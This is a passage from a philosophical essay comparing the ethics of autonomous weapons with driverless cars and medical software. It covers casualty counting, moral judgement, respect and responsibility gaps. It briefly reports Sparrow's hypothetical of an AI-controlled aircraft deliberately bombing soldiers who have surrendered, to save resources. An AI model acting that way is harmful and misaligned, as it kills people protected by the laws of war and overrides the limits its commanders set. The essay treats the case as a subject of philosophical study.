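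These answers are shocking, but they don't show how often soldiers kill people they should have spared. A robot would not kick anyone, but that gives it no advantage over a missile. Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties for the US military and at CNA, a research organisation near Washington, stresses mistakes rather than cruelty. He found that American forces in Afghanistan often killed civilians because they mistook them for fighters, not only because the civilians were near a real target. Some of these mistakes come from fear, which would support Arkin. Others come from poor information, such as an old map, and a robot with the same map would make them too.

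The American investigation of the Kunduz strike, for example, found that the aircraft's crew had taken off without the list of protected sites, which would have identified the hospital. A drone built to Arkin's design would have held its fire only if somebody had loaded the list. Engineers could fit the same safeguard to a crewed aircraft, so it is a reason to let machines stop an attack but doesn't show that they should be allowed to start one.

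Critics of Arkin reply that cameras and software can't tell fighters from civilians. The Dakota article answers that this is a question for research, and that the task is sometimes easy, as when a large red cross marks a hospital roof. Both points are fair, but if the question is empirical, Arkin's defenders need data too. A low number of wrongful killings is also not enough to justify the weapons, because a robot can achieve it by rarely firing, and an army that cannot win that way will tell its engineers to lower the threshold for firing.

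### Why armies have no comparable record

Calculating a crash rate requires a reliable count of crashes, but armies don't reliably count the civilians they kill. There are usually witnesses, an ambulance and an insurance claim after a car accident, whereas an attacker may have only a video of a collapsed roof after an air strike. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found in northern Iraq that the count can rise more than thirtyfold when somebody goes to look.

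Even when everyone agrees on the number of dead, they may not agree on who was a civilian. Relatives and armed groups may have reasons to deny that a man was a fighter, and the army that killed him has a reason to say that he was. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that American officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Under that rule, a weapon that killed only men of military age could be recorded as killing no civilians, whoever the men were. If an attack killed 40 fighters, 30 civilian men of military age, and 30 women and children, the army could record 30 per cent of the dead as civilians when the true share was 60 per cent.

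It is also unclear what should replace miles as the basis for comparing weapons with soldiers. Suppose soldiers carry out 10 attacks, killing 10 fighters and 5 civilians, and autonomous weapons carry out 30, killing 40 fighters and 12 civilians. The weapons kill fewer civilians per attack (0.4 instead of 0.5) and per fighter killed (0.3 instead of 0.5), but more than twice as many in total. Which measure is right depends on whether the extra attacks should have happened.

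Nobody can test autonomous weapons in a trial like MASAI, which could assign women at random because both screening procedures were meant to help them. Assigning villages at random to attack by soldiers or by drones would be monstrous. Without random assignment, commanders would probably use the machines where identification is easiest, such as open country, which would make them look safer than they are.

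An army could partly copy the Spanish design by running the software on footage from real missions, without letting it fire, and comparing its choices with the crew's. This would be worth doing, and it would show how often the two disagree. To find out which was right, though, the army would need an independent check, like a biopsy in medicine. That would mean investigating on the ground, often in enemy territory. If the army instead treated the crew's judgement as the truth, the software could never be shown to be better. The comparison also leaves out whatever the enemy will do to deceive the software once it is in use. Arkin may be right that a machine could outdo the average soldier, but nobody has yet shown that one can.

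### Better for whom

Suppose Arkin is right. In driving, fewer mistakes are good for almost everyone on the road, whoever owns the car. Even a bank robber's car should steer around pedestrians, and if good steering also helps him escape, that is a small drawback. Accurate diagnosis is likewise good for the patient, almost regardless of who owns the hospital. When a new machine makes people worse off, as when taxis start using a quiet street, the reason is hardly ever that the machine is too accurate.

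An accurate weapon misses civilians and hits soldiers. For McMahan, whether hitting soldiers is good depends on whether they are liable to attack. In his example, a Polish soldier resisting the German invasion in 1939 was not liable, so a German weapon that hit him more reliably would have been worse than one that missed.

Suppose an invading army attacks a town. With ordinary weapons it would kill 40 defenders and 20 civilians, and with accurate autonomous ones 70 defenders and 5 civilians. On the traditional view that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, the autonomous weapons are an improvement because civilian deaths fall from 20 to 5. On McMahan's view the defenders are innocent too, so the number of innocent people killed rises from 60 to 75. If the defenders used the same weapons against the invaders, with the same results, he would count only the civilian deaths, assuming that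 all the invaders were liable, and the number would fall from 20 to 5. On his view, then, whether the same weapon with the same error rate is an improvement depends on whether the side using it has a just cause.

A reasonable reply is that accuracy still spares civilians on both sides, so if the invaders are going to attack anyway, the townspeople should hope they use the more accurate weapon. This is right if the army uses its accuracy only to avoid civilians. If it still kills 40 defenders but 5 civilians instead of 20, innocent deaths fall from 60 to 45 even on McMahan's count, which includes the defenders. But armies normally want accuracy so they can destroy more of the enemy, which may also help an unjust army win.

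The reply is stronger as an argument about law. Nearly every government believes or claims that its own cause is just, so a treaty that allowed accurate weapons only to the just side would restrain nobody. McMahan accepts that the laws of war should, for now, treat both sides alike. States might therefore sensibly agree to permit whatever weapons kill the fewest civilians. The invaders could then use those weapons lawfully, though on McMahan's view they would still be acting wrongly.

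Another worry is that safer weapons make wars easier to start, since a government that loses few soldiers has less to fear from its voters. Erich Riesen, a philosopher who opposes a ban, replies in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, that the same objection applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, including remotely piloted drones, and that its size is an empirical matter. Both claims seem true, but the first doesn't answer the objection, because someone who thinks drones have already made governments too ready to attack will object to autonomous weapons for the same reason.

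### Sparing one's own soldiers

"Safer" can also mean safer for the people who use the weapon. Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, defended remotely piloted drones in 2010 with his principle of unnecessary risk. Roughly, a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary deadly risks. He argued that an army doing something just has a duty to send a drone instead of a crewed aircraft if it can do so without losing much capability. Armies have long acted on the same idea by giving soldiers spears, guns and tanks.

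Protecting one's own soldiers has no close equivalent in automated driving or medicine. A driverless taxi has no driver to die in a crash, but that is a small part of the case for it, and a radiologist runs no risk in reading a scan. In war, this protection may be the main appeal of an autonomous weapon. Protecting soldiers is a separate benefit from sparing civilians, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, since a weapon could save every soldier in a platoon and still kill more civilians than the platoon would have.

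Strawser's principle also covers only just actions. It therefore does not apply to an army carrying out an unjust invasion, which could keep its soldiers safe by not invading. Strawser did not think the principle justified autonomous weapons. He considered it a strong reason that others could outweigh, and thought the principled objections to these weapons did outweigh it.

Riesen thinks Strawser abandoned the argument too early. A pilot who bombs from a bunker in Nevada is already about as safe from the enemy as anyone can be, so taking the decision away from him saves no lives on his side. But he may suffer trauma and guilt, and Riesen would extend the principle to cover psychological and moral risks as well. On this version, an autonomous weapon need only match human operators, on average, at following the laws of war, because the benefit to the operators is then enough reason to prefer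 it.

But an army must still show that the weapon matches them, which would be very hard for the reasons above. If the army is wrong, the operator suffers less distress but some villagers are killed. Riesen says the reliability of such weapons is an open question, and he argues only for continuing to develop them, which is easier to defend than using them. His argument would also be stronger in a place like eastern Ukraine than in Nevada. Where the enemy jams radio links, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be an infantryman crossing a field, and then even Strawser's original principle counts in the drone's favour.

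Riesen adds that machines can use non-lethal force at no risk to anyone on their own side. He mentions the engineer John Canning, who wanted to build a machine that would destroy people's weapons and leave the people alone. Civilians who carry guns for protection would then lose only their guns. But Riesen acknowledges that remotely controlled machines could do this too.

### Permitted and required

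If a machine does a legitimate job with fewer bad mistakes than the person it replaces, that is normally a good reason to permit it. Waymo's cars meet this standard, at least for injuries on city streets. The company cites a RAND study which found that putting slightly safer cars on the road early would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That is a reason not to delay self-driving cars, but it would take much more to justify banning sober, careful people from driving themselves.

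Oddly, the argument that a safer machine must be used is more direct for weapons than for cars. Under Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol, the duty to take precautions already covers the choice of weapons. If an army had an autonomous weapon and good evidence that it achieved the same military result with fewer civilian deaths, the army would have a strong legal reason to use it.

But this rule covers how to carry out an attack and doesn't permit anyone to attack. A man determined to rob a bank ought to leave his gun unloaded, but he still has no right to the money. Likewise, an invading army ought to choose the weapon that kills fewer civilians, but on McMahan's view it may not use that weapon against the soldiers defending the town.

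## Whether the decision-maker must judge morally and act for the right reasons

Some philosophers would object to letting a machine choose whom to kill even if it picked lawful targets more reliably than any soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for an objection of this kind. They thought that many existing objections, such as the complaint that cameras confuse farmers with fighters, would disappear with better engineering, and that many would also condemn driverless cars, which most people welcome. The paper offers two arguments meant to hold however good the machines become, which the three philosophers hoped would not rule out driverless cars.

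### Judgement that no rulebook contains

Purves and colleagues argue that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because a program is a list of instructions and nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. The argument applies to weapons only with the further premise that whoever decides to kill must exercise moral judgement, which they take from just war theory.

The claim that morality cannot be fully written down as rules is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that however carefully someone wrote out the rules of good conduct, applying them mechanically would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles, such as W. D. Ross, usually think that people need judgement to apply them.

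Walzer discusses a case from the Spanish Civil War in which George Orwell had a shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, and didn't fire. The man was a combatant and had not surrendered, so no rule of war protected him. An engineer could program a weapon to spare men who are holding up their trousers. But that would be a bad rule if the man were carrying a message that would bring shells down on a village, and it wouldn't cover a soldier who was taking a bath.

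In *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), the philosopher John Danaher doubts that machines need written principles. In machine learning, programmers supply many sample cases and the program finds its own pattern in them. He also mentions copying a human brain in software, which is still speculative, whereas machine learning is now the normal way to build software that recognises things.

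The argument seems to depend on an ambiguity in the word "rule". The instructions a trained program follows are long strings of arithmetic that nobody could read as moral principles. McDowell argued that people cannot state morality as a set of principles and then apply them mechanically. He did not show that no calculation could reach the same verdicts as a sensible person. Purves and colleagues need something closer to this stronger claim, and they cite in support the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that lists of instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. Such predictions have a poor record. Dreyfus, for example, scorned chess programs in the 1960s and lost to one in 1967.

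Purves and colleagues also mention the view that moral judgement requires consciousness. If that is right, a machine might reach all the right verdicts without making moral judgements, and it would no longer matter whether anyone can write morality down. The question would then be whether a decision is worse because its maker was not conscious, which their other argument addresses.

Danaher distinguishes three kinds of mistake, which helps to show where a lack of moral judgement would do damage. A drone makes an empirical mistake if it takes a shovel for a rifle. It makes a practical mistake if it fires two seconds late, after its target has driven up to a school. It makes a moral mistake if it treats destroying one lorry as enough to justify the deaths of ten villagers. Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do.

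This argument doesn't depend on harm being intended, since the villagers' deaths would be a side effect. If anything, it is stronger for foreseen harm, because assessing proportionality takes more judgement than recognising a tank. It also applies to software that gives the last intensive care bed to one patient rather than another. It hardly applies to Nolla's acne creams, or to a taxi that brakes for a pedestrian, because nobody disputes what the software should do there. Where a car's software has to weigh one person's safety against another's, engineers have time to discuss the recurring cases, whereas a commander's estimate of a lorry's military value may change within an hour.

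### The sociopathic soldier

According to the argument about reasons, whoever decides to kill someone must do so for the right reasons. A machine cannot, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. So it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if its verdicts are flawless.

On Scanlon's account, which Purves and colleagues cite, taking something as a reason means having an attitude, rather like a belief, about what counts in favour of an act. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold, but it doesn't act for a reason in this sense, because it doesn't regard the cold as counting in favour of heating. Purves and colleagues hold that no machine has such attitudes. In an example they borrow, a man who gives Mary flowers to cheer her up acts generously, but if he gives her the same flowers only to make her boyfriend jealous, he acts spitefully.

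Purves and colleagues imagine two soldiers fighting in a just war, one a racist and the other a sociopath. The racist kills only people he may lawfully kill, but he does it because he hates them. The sociopath gets no pleasure from killing, but he doesn't count the fact that an act will hurt someone as a reason against it. When a neighbouring state invades, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers while obeying the rules of distinction and proportionality. Purves and colleagues expect readers to find it troubling to send either man into battle. If the sociopath is troubling because he doesn't act for moral reasons, a machine is troubling for the same reason.

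Armies sometimes recruit sociopaths by accident. Purves and colleagues answer that failing to screen out a few is different from adopting a policy of filling the ranks with them, and that buying autonomous weapons is like adopting such a policy.

The example may be troubling for other reasons, though. We expect a man who is unmoved by suffering to start shooting prisoners once nobody is watching, and that expectation is hard to set aside even when the story says he follows the rules. He also fails to care about other people as a human being should, whereas nobody considers a guided missile callous.

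Surgery is a clearer test of whether a decision-maker must act for the right reasons. Suppose a surgeon has no interest in her patients as people and operates only because she enjoys difficult technical work, but fewer of her patients die than any other surgeon's. Most of us would choose her over a kind surgeon with a worse record. Purves and colleagues could reply that she is saving lives, whereas their requirement concerns decisions about taking them. That seems fair, but it narrows the requirement, which would also have to cover unintended killing if it is to apply to an attacker who kills villagers as a side effect.

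Purves and colleagues also accept an odd consequence of their view for landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose whom to kill without having any reasons, so it is open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which chooses nobody. They say this objection is only pro tanto, and that sparing the children counts in favor of the mine that can tell the difference.

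The weight of the objection therefore matters a good deal. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a soldier who picks a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that does so 5 per cent of the time. If each kills 1,000 people, the soldier kills 200 wrongly and the machine 50. Suppose that every killing by the machine is also bad because no one acted for the right reasons, and that this is *w* times as bad as killing the wrong person. Measured in wrong killings, the machine's total is then 50 + 1,000*w* and the soldier's is 200, so the machine is better if *w* is below 0.15. To prefer the soldier, one has to think that seven killings by a machine are at least as bad in this respect as one killing of the wrong person. Purves and colleagues don't set a figure, but they say that significantly better performance could outweigh their objection.

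### Why the cars are supposed to escape

A driverless car might also have to choose who dies, as on Lin's cliff road, and it can no more act for reasons than a drone can. According to Dombrovszki, Purves and colleagues give two replies. First, people build cars for a peaceful purpose, to make traffic safer. Second, cars would make lethal choices only rarely, whereas a weapon makes them continually because that is its function. If these replies fail, Purves and colleagues are prepared to accept that we should set a high bar for any artificial intelligence that makes morally serious decisions, and that perhaps none could meet it.

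The charge of a double standard is therefore less damaging to them than to most critics of autonomous weapons. Because they claim only a pro tanto reason, they can apply it to cars and still think that the lives the cars save outweigh it.

Dombrovszki objects that the rarity of lethal decisions is only a matter of degree. Purves and colleagues would have to say how many such decisions a machine may make in its life, and they don't. Dombrovszki adds that only accidental killings of civilians should count, since combatants are legitimate targets, and that the difference between cars and weapons is then slight. But the sociopathic soldier kills only legitimate targets, so anyone who leaves lawful killings out of the count has already rejected the argument about reasons.

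The demand for a number is fairer, but a pro tanto reason doesn't need a cutoff. Ten broken promises are worse than one, even if we don't know how many it takes to make someone a bad friend. A bigger problem is that counting lethal choices could favour the weapons. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If all those miles were driverless and a car had to choose between two deaths once in every 300 million miles, there would be 10,000 such choices a year. An army might well use autonomous weapons less often than that. Lethal choices would be rare for each car but not for the whole system, so Purves and colleagues need a reason to care about how rare they are for each car.

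Dombrovszki thinks the point about peaceful ends is the real source of people's hostility to these weapons. He replies that their purpose in a just war is decent too, since an army uses them to protect civilians and end the fighting sooner. He is right about the ultimate aims, but the weapon, unlike the car, achieves them by killing people, which is the distinction behind the doctrine of double effect. So the defence of the cars relies on the difference between intended and unintended harm, although the original argument never mentioned intention.

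The appeal to peaceful ends also leads to a dilemma. A car has no ends of its own, so the peaceful ends must belong to its engineers and owners. If their ends can make up for the car's lack of reasons, a commander's good reasons should be able to make up for a weapon's. If they can't, a car that chooses its victim is as defective as the weapon. Purves and colleagues could reply that good ends don't supply the missing reasons but only weigh against their absence. But then a commander's good ends would also weigh against it, and the cars would be preferable simply because they do more good and kill fewer people.

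Dombrovszki also denies that soldiers need the right intentions. Traditional just war theory requires them of the leaders who take a country to war. He thinks it is enough if commanders give their orders with the right intention, since they bear the responsibility. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to every act of every soldier, with support from writers such as Thomas Nagel. Dombrovszki seems to describe the tradition better, since a soldier who shoots a lawful target out of hatred hasn't committed a war crime.

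Purves and colleagues reply that we still care about the motives of a police officer who is only doing her job. We do, but if a racist officer catches a burglar in the act, we don't think the burglar should go free. We think the officer should not be in the police, largely because of what she will do to innocent people. Her motives bear on whether to employ her because they predict her conduct. We would have to predict a machine's conduct from tests instead.

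Dombrovszki points out that the likeness to a sociopath is deliberate, because armies want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense to distract them. That is a poor defence, since a machine that obeys precisely will also obey bad orders. In 1968, during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between American soldiers and the villagers they were about to kill, and got some of the villagers out. A machine without moral reasons would not have done that unless somebody had foreseen the situation. This may be the best practical argument for having people on a battlefield who can act for moral reasons, though it applies to how they respond to wicked orders, not to every shot they fire.

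### Soldiers with bad reasons

Real soldiers don't always kill for the right reasons either. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that it is morally better to deploy a machine that cannot act for the wrong reason than ordinary soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right one. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable for their reasons alone, and the lives that machines preserve might outweigh even this. Young also considers whether a weapon simply expresses its commander's reasons, and doesn't think this gives an army grounds to favour even ideal soldiers.

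Whether Young is right about ordinary troops depends on how often soldiers kill for bad reasons, and on how much worse that is than killing for no reason. Suppose that soldiers kill 100 people, 90 for the right reason and 10 out of hatred, while machines kill 100 for no reason. If a killing out of hatred is three times as bad in this respect as a killing for no reason, the soldiers' total is 30 and the machines' is 100, so the soldiers are better. The machines are better only if hatred is more than ten times as bad. If half the soldiers' killings come from hatred, it need only be more than twice as bad. Young's conclusion is therefore more convincing for brutalised armies than for disciplined ones, unless the absence of reasons hardly matters, in which case Purves and colleagues were wrong to begin with.

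Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument of Purves and colleagues as unsound. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to reduce it to absurdity by imagining a war in which both sides agree to keep every human being at home, machines fight machines in a zone without civilians, and everyone accepts the result. Madock argues that this war must be permissible because nobody dies, but that on the view of Purves and colleagues, using the machines is wrong because they still can't act for the right reasons.

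This doesn't refute them, because they object to machines that make life-and-death decisions, and Madock's war involves no such decisions. Madock's broader complaint is stronger. The worst thing about war is that people suffer and die, and an objection to autonomous weapons that ignores this may identify something regrettable without identifying what makes using them wrong.

### Treating a hard choice as hard

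Linda Eggert, a philosopher at Stanford, asks whether we lose anything of moral importance by delegating some decisions to AI, even if it would decide better. In AI2050's *Community Perspective* interview, she says that people may want a right to a human decision because of its effects, such as being able to plead their case. They may also think that certain decisions about a person are for another person to make, whatever the effects. She thinks morality involves working out what to do, but also seeing what a choice sacrifices and responding to that.

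A person can recognise that a choice is hard, and perhaps a machine can't. This doesn't matter when a machine sorts cans from bottles. But a judge who sends someone to prison for ten years without seeing that the decision is grave has missed something, even if ten years is the right sentence.

Purves and colleagues find a similar thought in Bernard Williams. In his example, a traveller called Jim comes upon a captain who is about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thought that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would probably be right to say that Jim should shoot. One way to read his complaint is that the utilitarian finds this obvious, as the sociopathic soldier would.

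Having a person decide doesn't guarantee that anyone will treat the choice as hard. An Israeli officer who reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving each bombing was hardly treating those decisions as grave. People can also take such choices seriously in advance, as when engineers argue about how many combatants a weapon should miss to avoid killing one civilian. That has some of the same value, although the engineers are thinking about a kind of case rather than a particular man in a trench.

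Recognising hard choices can also harm soldiers, who may suffer for years afterwards. As Riesen argued, sparing them this is a benefit of autonomous weapons. Strawser himself has written, with Michael Robillard, that a society can exploit soldiers by giving them moral choices they aren't equipped to handle. But Purves and colleagues think armies should respond by choosing soldiers who can cope, not by sending machines that feel nothing.

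This concern applies even when no one intends harm. A doctor choosing which patient gets the last ventilator intends no harm to the other, yet something would be wrong with her if she treated the choice like sorting cans. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons together, and assumes for the sake of argument that such systems' actions are fundamentally their own. But most of a car's decisions are easy. If it has to choose between two pedestrians, a human driver would probably not have had time to struggle with the choice either, so little is lost by leaving it to the car.

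### Killing as a relation between persons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might meet the usual rules of war in some limited roles, though he thinks this unlikely for the foreseeable future against infantry in a city. His objection in *Robots and Respect* (2016) starts from an essay by Nagel, who distinguished the people someone deals with directly from others his acts affect. Nagel held that attacking a man is a way of dealing with him, and that something about the man himself must justify it, such as that he is shooting at you. A terror bomber has no such justification for killing civilians.

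Sparrow concludes that an attacker must relate to his target as one person to another and respect the target's humanity. A machine can't do this, so the relation is missing if the machine does the killing. But he admits that the argument is weaker if the machine is only a means that soldiers use. The soldiers then stand in the relation, as an artillery crew does, and the remaining question is whether this way of killing is disrespectful. He thinks that is largely a matter of convention, just as some societies honour their dead by burying them and others by burning them. Madock explains that Sparrow treats public revulsion at autonomous weapons as evidence of what the convention is.

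But conventions change. Some European knights thought it disgraceful to be shot by a commoner with a gun, a feeling that faded soon after the knights themselves disappeared. Sparrow could answer that a convention binds as long as people hold it, just as spitting on a corpse is insulting even though a different gesture might have meant the same thing. His objection would then fade if people got used to the weapons, which is a problem for critics who want a permanent ban.

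Sparrow's objection holds only if autonomous weapons convey less respect than the weapons armies already accept. Jenkins and Purves call this contrast illusory in their reply, whose main title is also *Robots and Respect*. It is hard to say, for example, how a cruise missile expresses respect for the people in the building it hits.

In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?*, Sparrow argues that distinction and proportionality can't explain why some weapons are evil in themselves. Nearly any weapon can satisfy those rules in some circumstances, and if breaking them made a weapon evil, the extra category would be unnecessary. He doesn't think an appeal to suffering succeeds either, since accepted weapons also cause terrible suffering. His argument therefore depends heavily on the idea of respect, but the problem of the cruise missile remains. Either the missile is disrespectful too, along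 with much of modern war, or personal recognition of the target isn't essential. Skerker and colleagues later tried to avoid relying on personal recognition by appealing to a contract between soldiers.

Sparrow's argument may become easier to defend if armies automate more. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, he turns from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. An officer who sends a drone to a line of trees has at least chosen the trees. If software also chose the place and time, it would be much harder to find a person who was dealing with the soldiers there.

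Patients and pedestrians have a claim to this kind of respect only on some versions of the argument. On Nagel's version, the claim belongs to people whom someone attacks, so the act must be aimed at a person, which is very close to requiring that the harm be intended. A pedestrian whom a taxi hits by accident is affected but not attacked, and the same is true of a villager who dies beside a lawful target. Sparrow's objection therefore protects soldiers better than civilians, which is strange because most critics worry more about civilians.

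The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* defends a broader version, on which anyone whose act affects another human being owes that person respect and must take that into account. Its example is software that judges offenders, which might consider more evidence than a human judge but can't put itself in the offender's place. Intention is irrelevant on this version, and patients and pedestrians are owed respect too.

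The broader version applies to some patients. If software refuses a woman an intensive care bed or orders doctors to medicate her by force, she can reasonably want a person to consider what it would be like to be her. European Union law already recognises something similar by giving people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, with an exception if they explicitly consent. A patient who asks Nolla's app for a cream has no such complaint, and neither does someone who buys aspirin from a machine.

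The requirement that a decision-maker judge morally and act for the right reasons suits pedestrians less well than targets of lethal force. A human driver who runs over a pedestrian usually didn't see her in time, so he had no attitude towards her, respectful or otherwise. Pedestrians often look for a driver's eyes before stepping off the kerb, but mainly to find out whether he will stop. A driverless car that stopped reliably and signalled beforehand would give them most of what they are looking for.

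## Who answers for wrongful deaths

When a soldier shoots a prisoner or a driver runs over a pedestrian, there is usually someone to question, sue or punish. If software made the fatal choice, it is harder to identify that person. The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Sparrow (2007) used the idea to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*.

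### The programmer, the commander and the machine

Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that detects that a column of enemy soldiers has laid down its weapons, then deliberately bombs them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow thinks nobody could fairly be tried for the aircraft's attack.

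The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things its programmers could not have predicted, and blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for the deaths an unreliable weapon causes, just as an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. But he argues that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less the commander's orders determine what it does, and the less fair it is to blame the commander. He also argues that we can't blame the machine, because we can blame only what we could punish, and punish only what can suffer. If a machine could suffer in a way that mattered as much as a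 person's suffering, sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths of enemies, and especially of civilians. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing a man, we treat him "like vermin", and his relatives never learn who killed him or why. Courts also couldn't enforce the rules of war without someone to hold responsible. He grants that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically make blame impossible.

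Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose, because he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery. If Ukrainian experts are right about the drone at Zaporizhzhia, people chose both the place and the kinds of target, so on Sparrow's view there are people to blame. The responsibility gap arises only if a machine acts for its own reasons, and it is doubtful that image-recognition software does. If such software bombed the column, either it failed to recognise the surrender, which might be an accident or negligence, or someone had set it up to ignore surrenders, which would be that person's crime.

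Convicting that person may still be difficult. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that even a commander or programmer who helped to cause an attack is criminally responsible only if he acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness, which is hard to prove when the machine behaved unpredictably. A commander can also answer for crimes by subordinates, but only if he had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for these weapons. It asks, in a question that Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) repeats, whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same model. The second answer seems better, since a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to check the other cars, but it would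 still not make commanders answerable for the first deaths.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to take the blame. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison instead supports holding commanders responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and Kony is clearly responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, a man who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible if she crashes, even if she can nearly drive. This seems right whenever the person in charge had reason to expect trouble, but it is less convincing for a commander who had the weapon thoroughly tested and found nothing wrong.

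### Supervisors of cars and weapons

Dombrovszki and other defenders of parity reply that if a responsibility gap rules out autonomous weapons, it should also rule out driverless cars and prescribing apps, since engineers can't fully predict these systems and nobody can punish them. Sparrow's premise is about war, but some of his reasons for it also apply to driverless taxis, because the family of a pedestrian killed by one also wants to know who is responsible and why she died.

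Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that automated cars or military robots normally create a responsibility gap. He thinks these machines act in collaboration with people who set their goals, watch them and can stop or change them. Those people are responsible, just as an adult who robs a bank with a child holding the gun is responsible even if the child does most of the work. The machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse them, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does. On this view, a real gap would require something like a robot that appeared on the battlefield out of nowhere.

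Nyholm thinks the harder question is which person is responsible, and contrasts two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, the company accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a truck, killing the Tesla's driver, the company said the customer was always in control. Nyholm suggests asking who could have stopped the car, whose preferences it was following, who was best placed to monitor it and who understood roughly how it worked. For a Waymo taxi, the answer to all four questions is the company.

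The answers can also point to different people. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They did not charge Uber, although its engineers had programmed the car to delay hard braking. Blaming the driver is convenient because she was there, but she may have had the least influence over how the car behaved.

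Nyholm's account fits some weapons badly. He counts officers as supervisors if they would stop using a robot that performed poorly. But nobody can recall a drone that has no antenna, and refusing to launch another one later does little to supervise the attack already under way. His point about random devices is more useful here, because it makes the officer responsible for launching something he could neither predict nor recall. But if an officer had good evidence that a weapon was safe, or a taxi company had good evidence that its cars were, and the machine then killed someone through a fault that nobody could reasonably have found, there may be nobody to blame. The defenders of parity are right that the responsibility gap is the same in these two cases.

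### Punishment and compensation

Linda Eggert argues in *Autonomised harming* that how much a gap in responsibility matters depends on why we want someone to be responsible. A court can justly punish only a person who is to blame, but others may owe compensation because they caused the harm or benefited from what caused it. When a wrongdoer dies, his victims still have a claim, even though he can no longer meet it himself. So a family may still be owed compensation for a killing when nobody is to blame for it.

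Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could agree beforehand to answer for what a machine does, in return for a prestigious office. This works well for compensation, just as a parent can agree to pay for any window a child breaks, but badly for punishment. A parent can't agree to go to prison for the child's crimes, and an officer who volunteers to take the blame for a malfunction doesn't thereby deserve to be punished.

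Eggert thinks that being able to put wrongs right has a value of its own, which could count against handing lethal decisions to machines. But this value can conflict with reducing harm. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people, with someone to blame for half of the deaths, and driverless cars would kill 40, with no one to blame for any of them. It would be bizarre to prefer the 100 deaths because more people could be punished for them. Eggert calls such a preference "fetishistic", since we care about remedying rights violations only because we care about the rights. If both options would do equal harm, she thinks we should prefer the one that lets us put wrongs right. She leaves open how much extra harm would outweigh this.

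Her distinction makes the conflict smaller than it first appears. If the families of all 40 victims receive compensation, the main loss is the chance to punish someone. Danaher calls this a "retribution gap" and thinks people will want a culprit and that a payment will not satisfy them. That may be true of the families, but there have always been road deaths without a culprit, such as those caused by a driver's unforeseeable heart attack.

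### Paying without blaming

British road law already separates compensation from blame. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to show that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government aims to bring fully into force in 2027, requires each self-driving car to have a company that answers for how it drives. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself.

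The insurer's liability gives companies a reason to make cars safer even when nobody is to blame for a death. Suppose a fleet kills one person per 100 million miles and the insurer pays £5 million for each death. Cover for deaths then costs 5p a mile. If better software halves the death rate, a company whose cars drive 200 million miles a year saves £5 million.

Blame still has a role, though a narrower one. The 2024 Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and a more serious crime if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result. This is useful because people write the reports, even when it is hard to say who was driving. In October 2023, for example, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to the company Cruise, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the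 dragging out of a report to the US federal regulator, and in 2024 it admitted this and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

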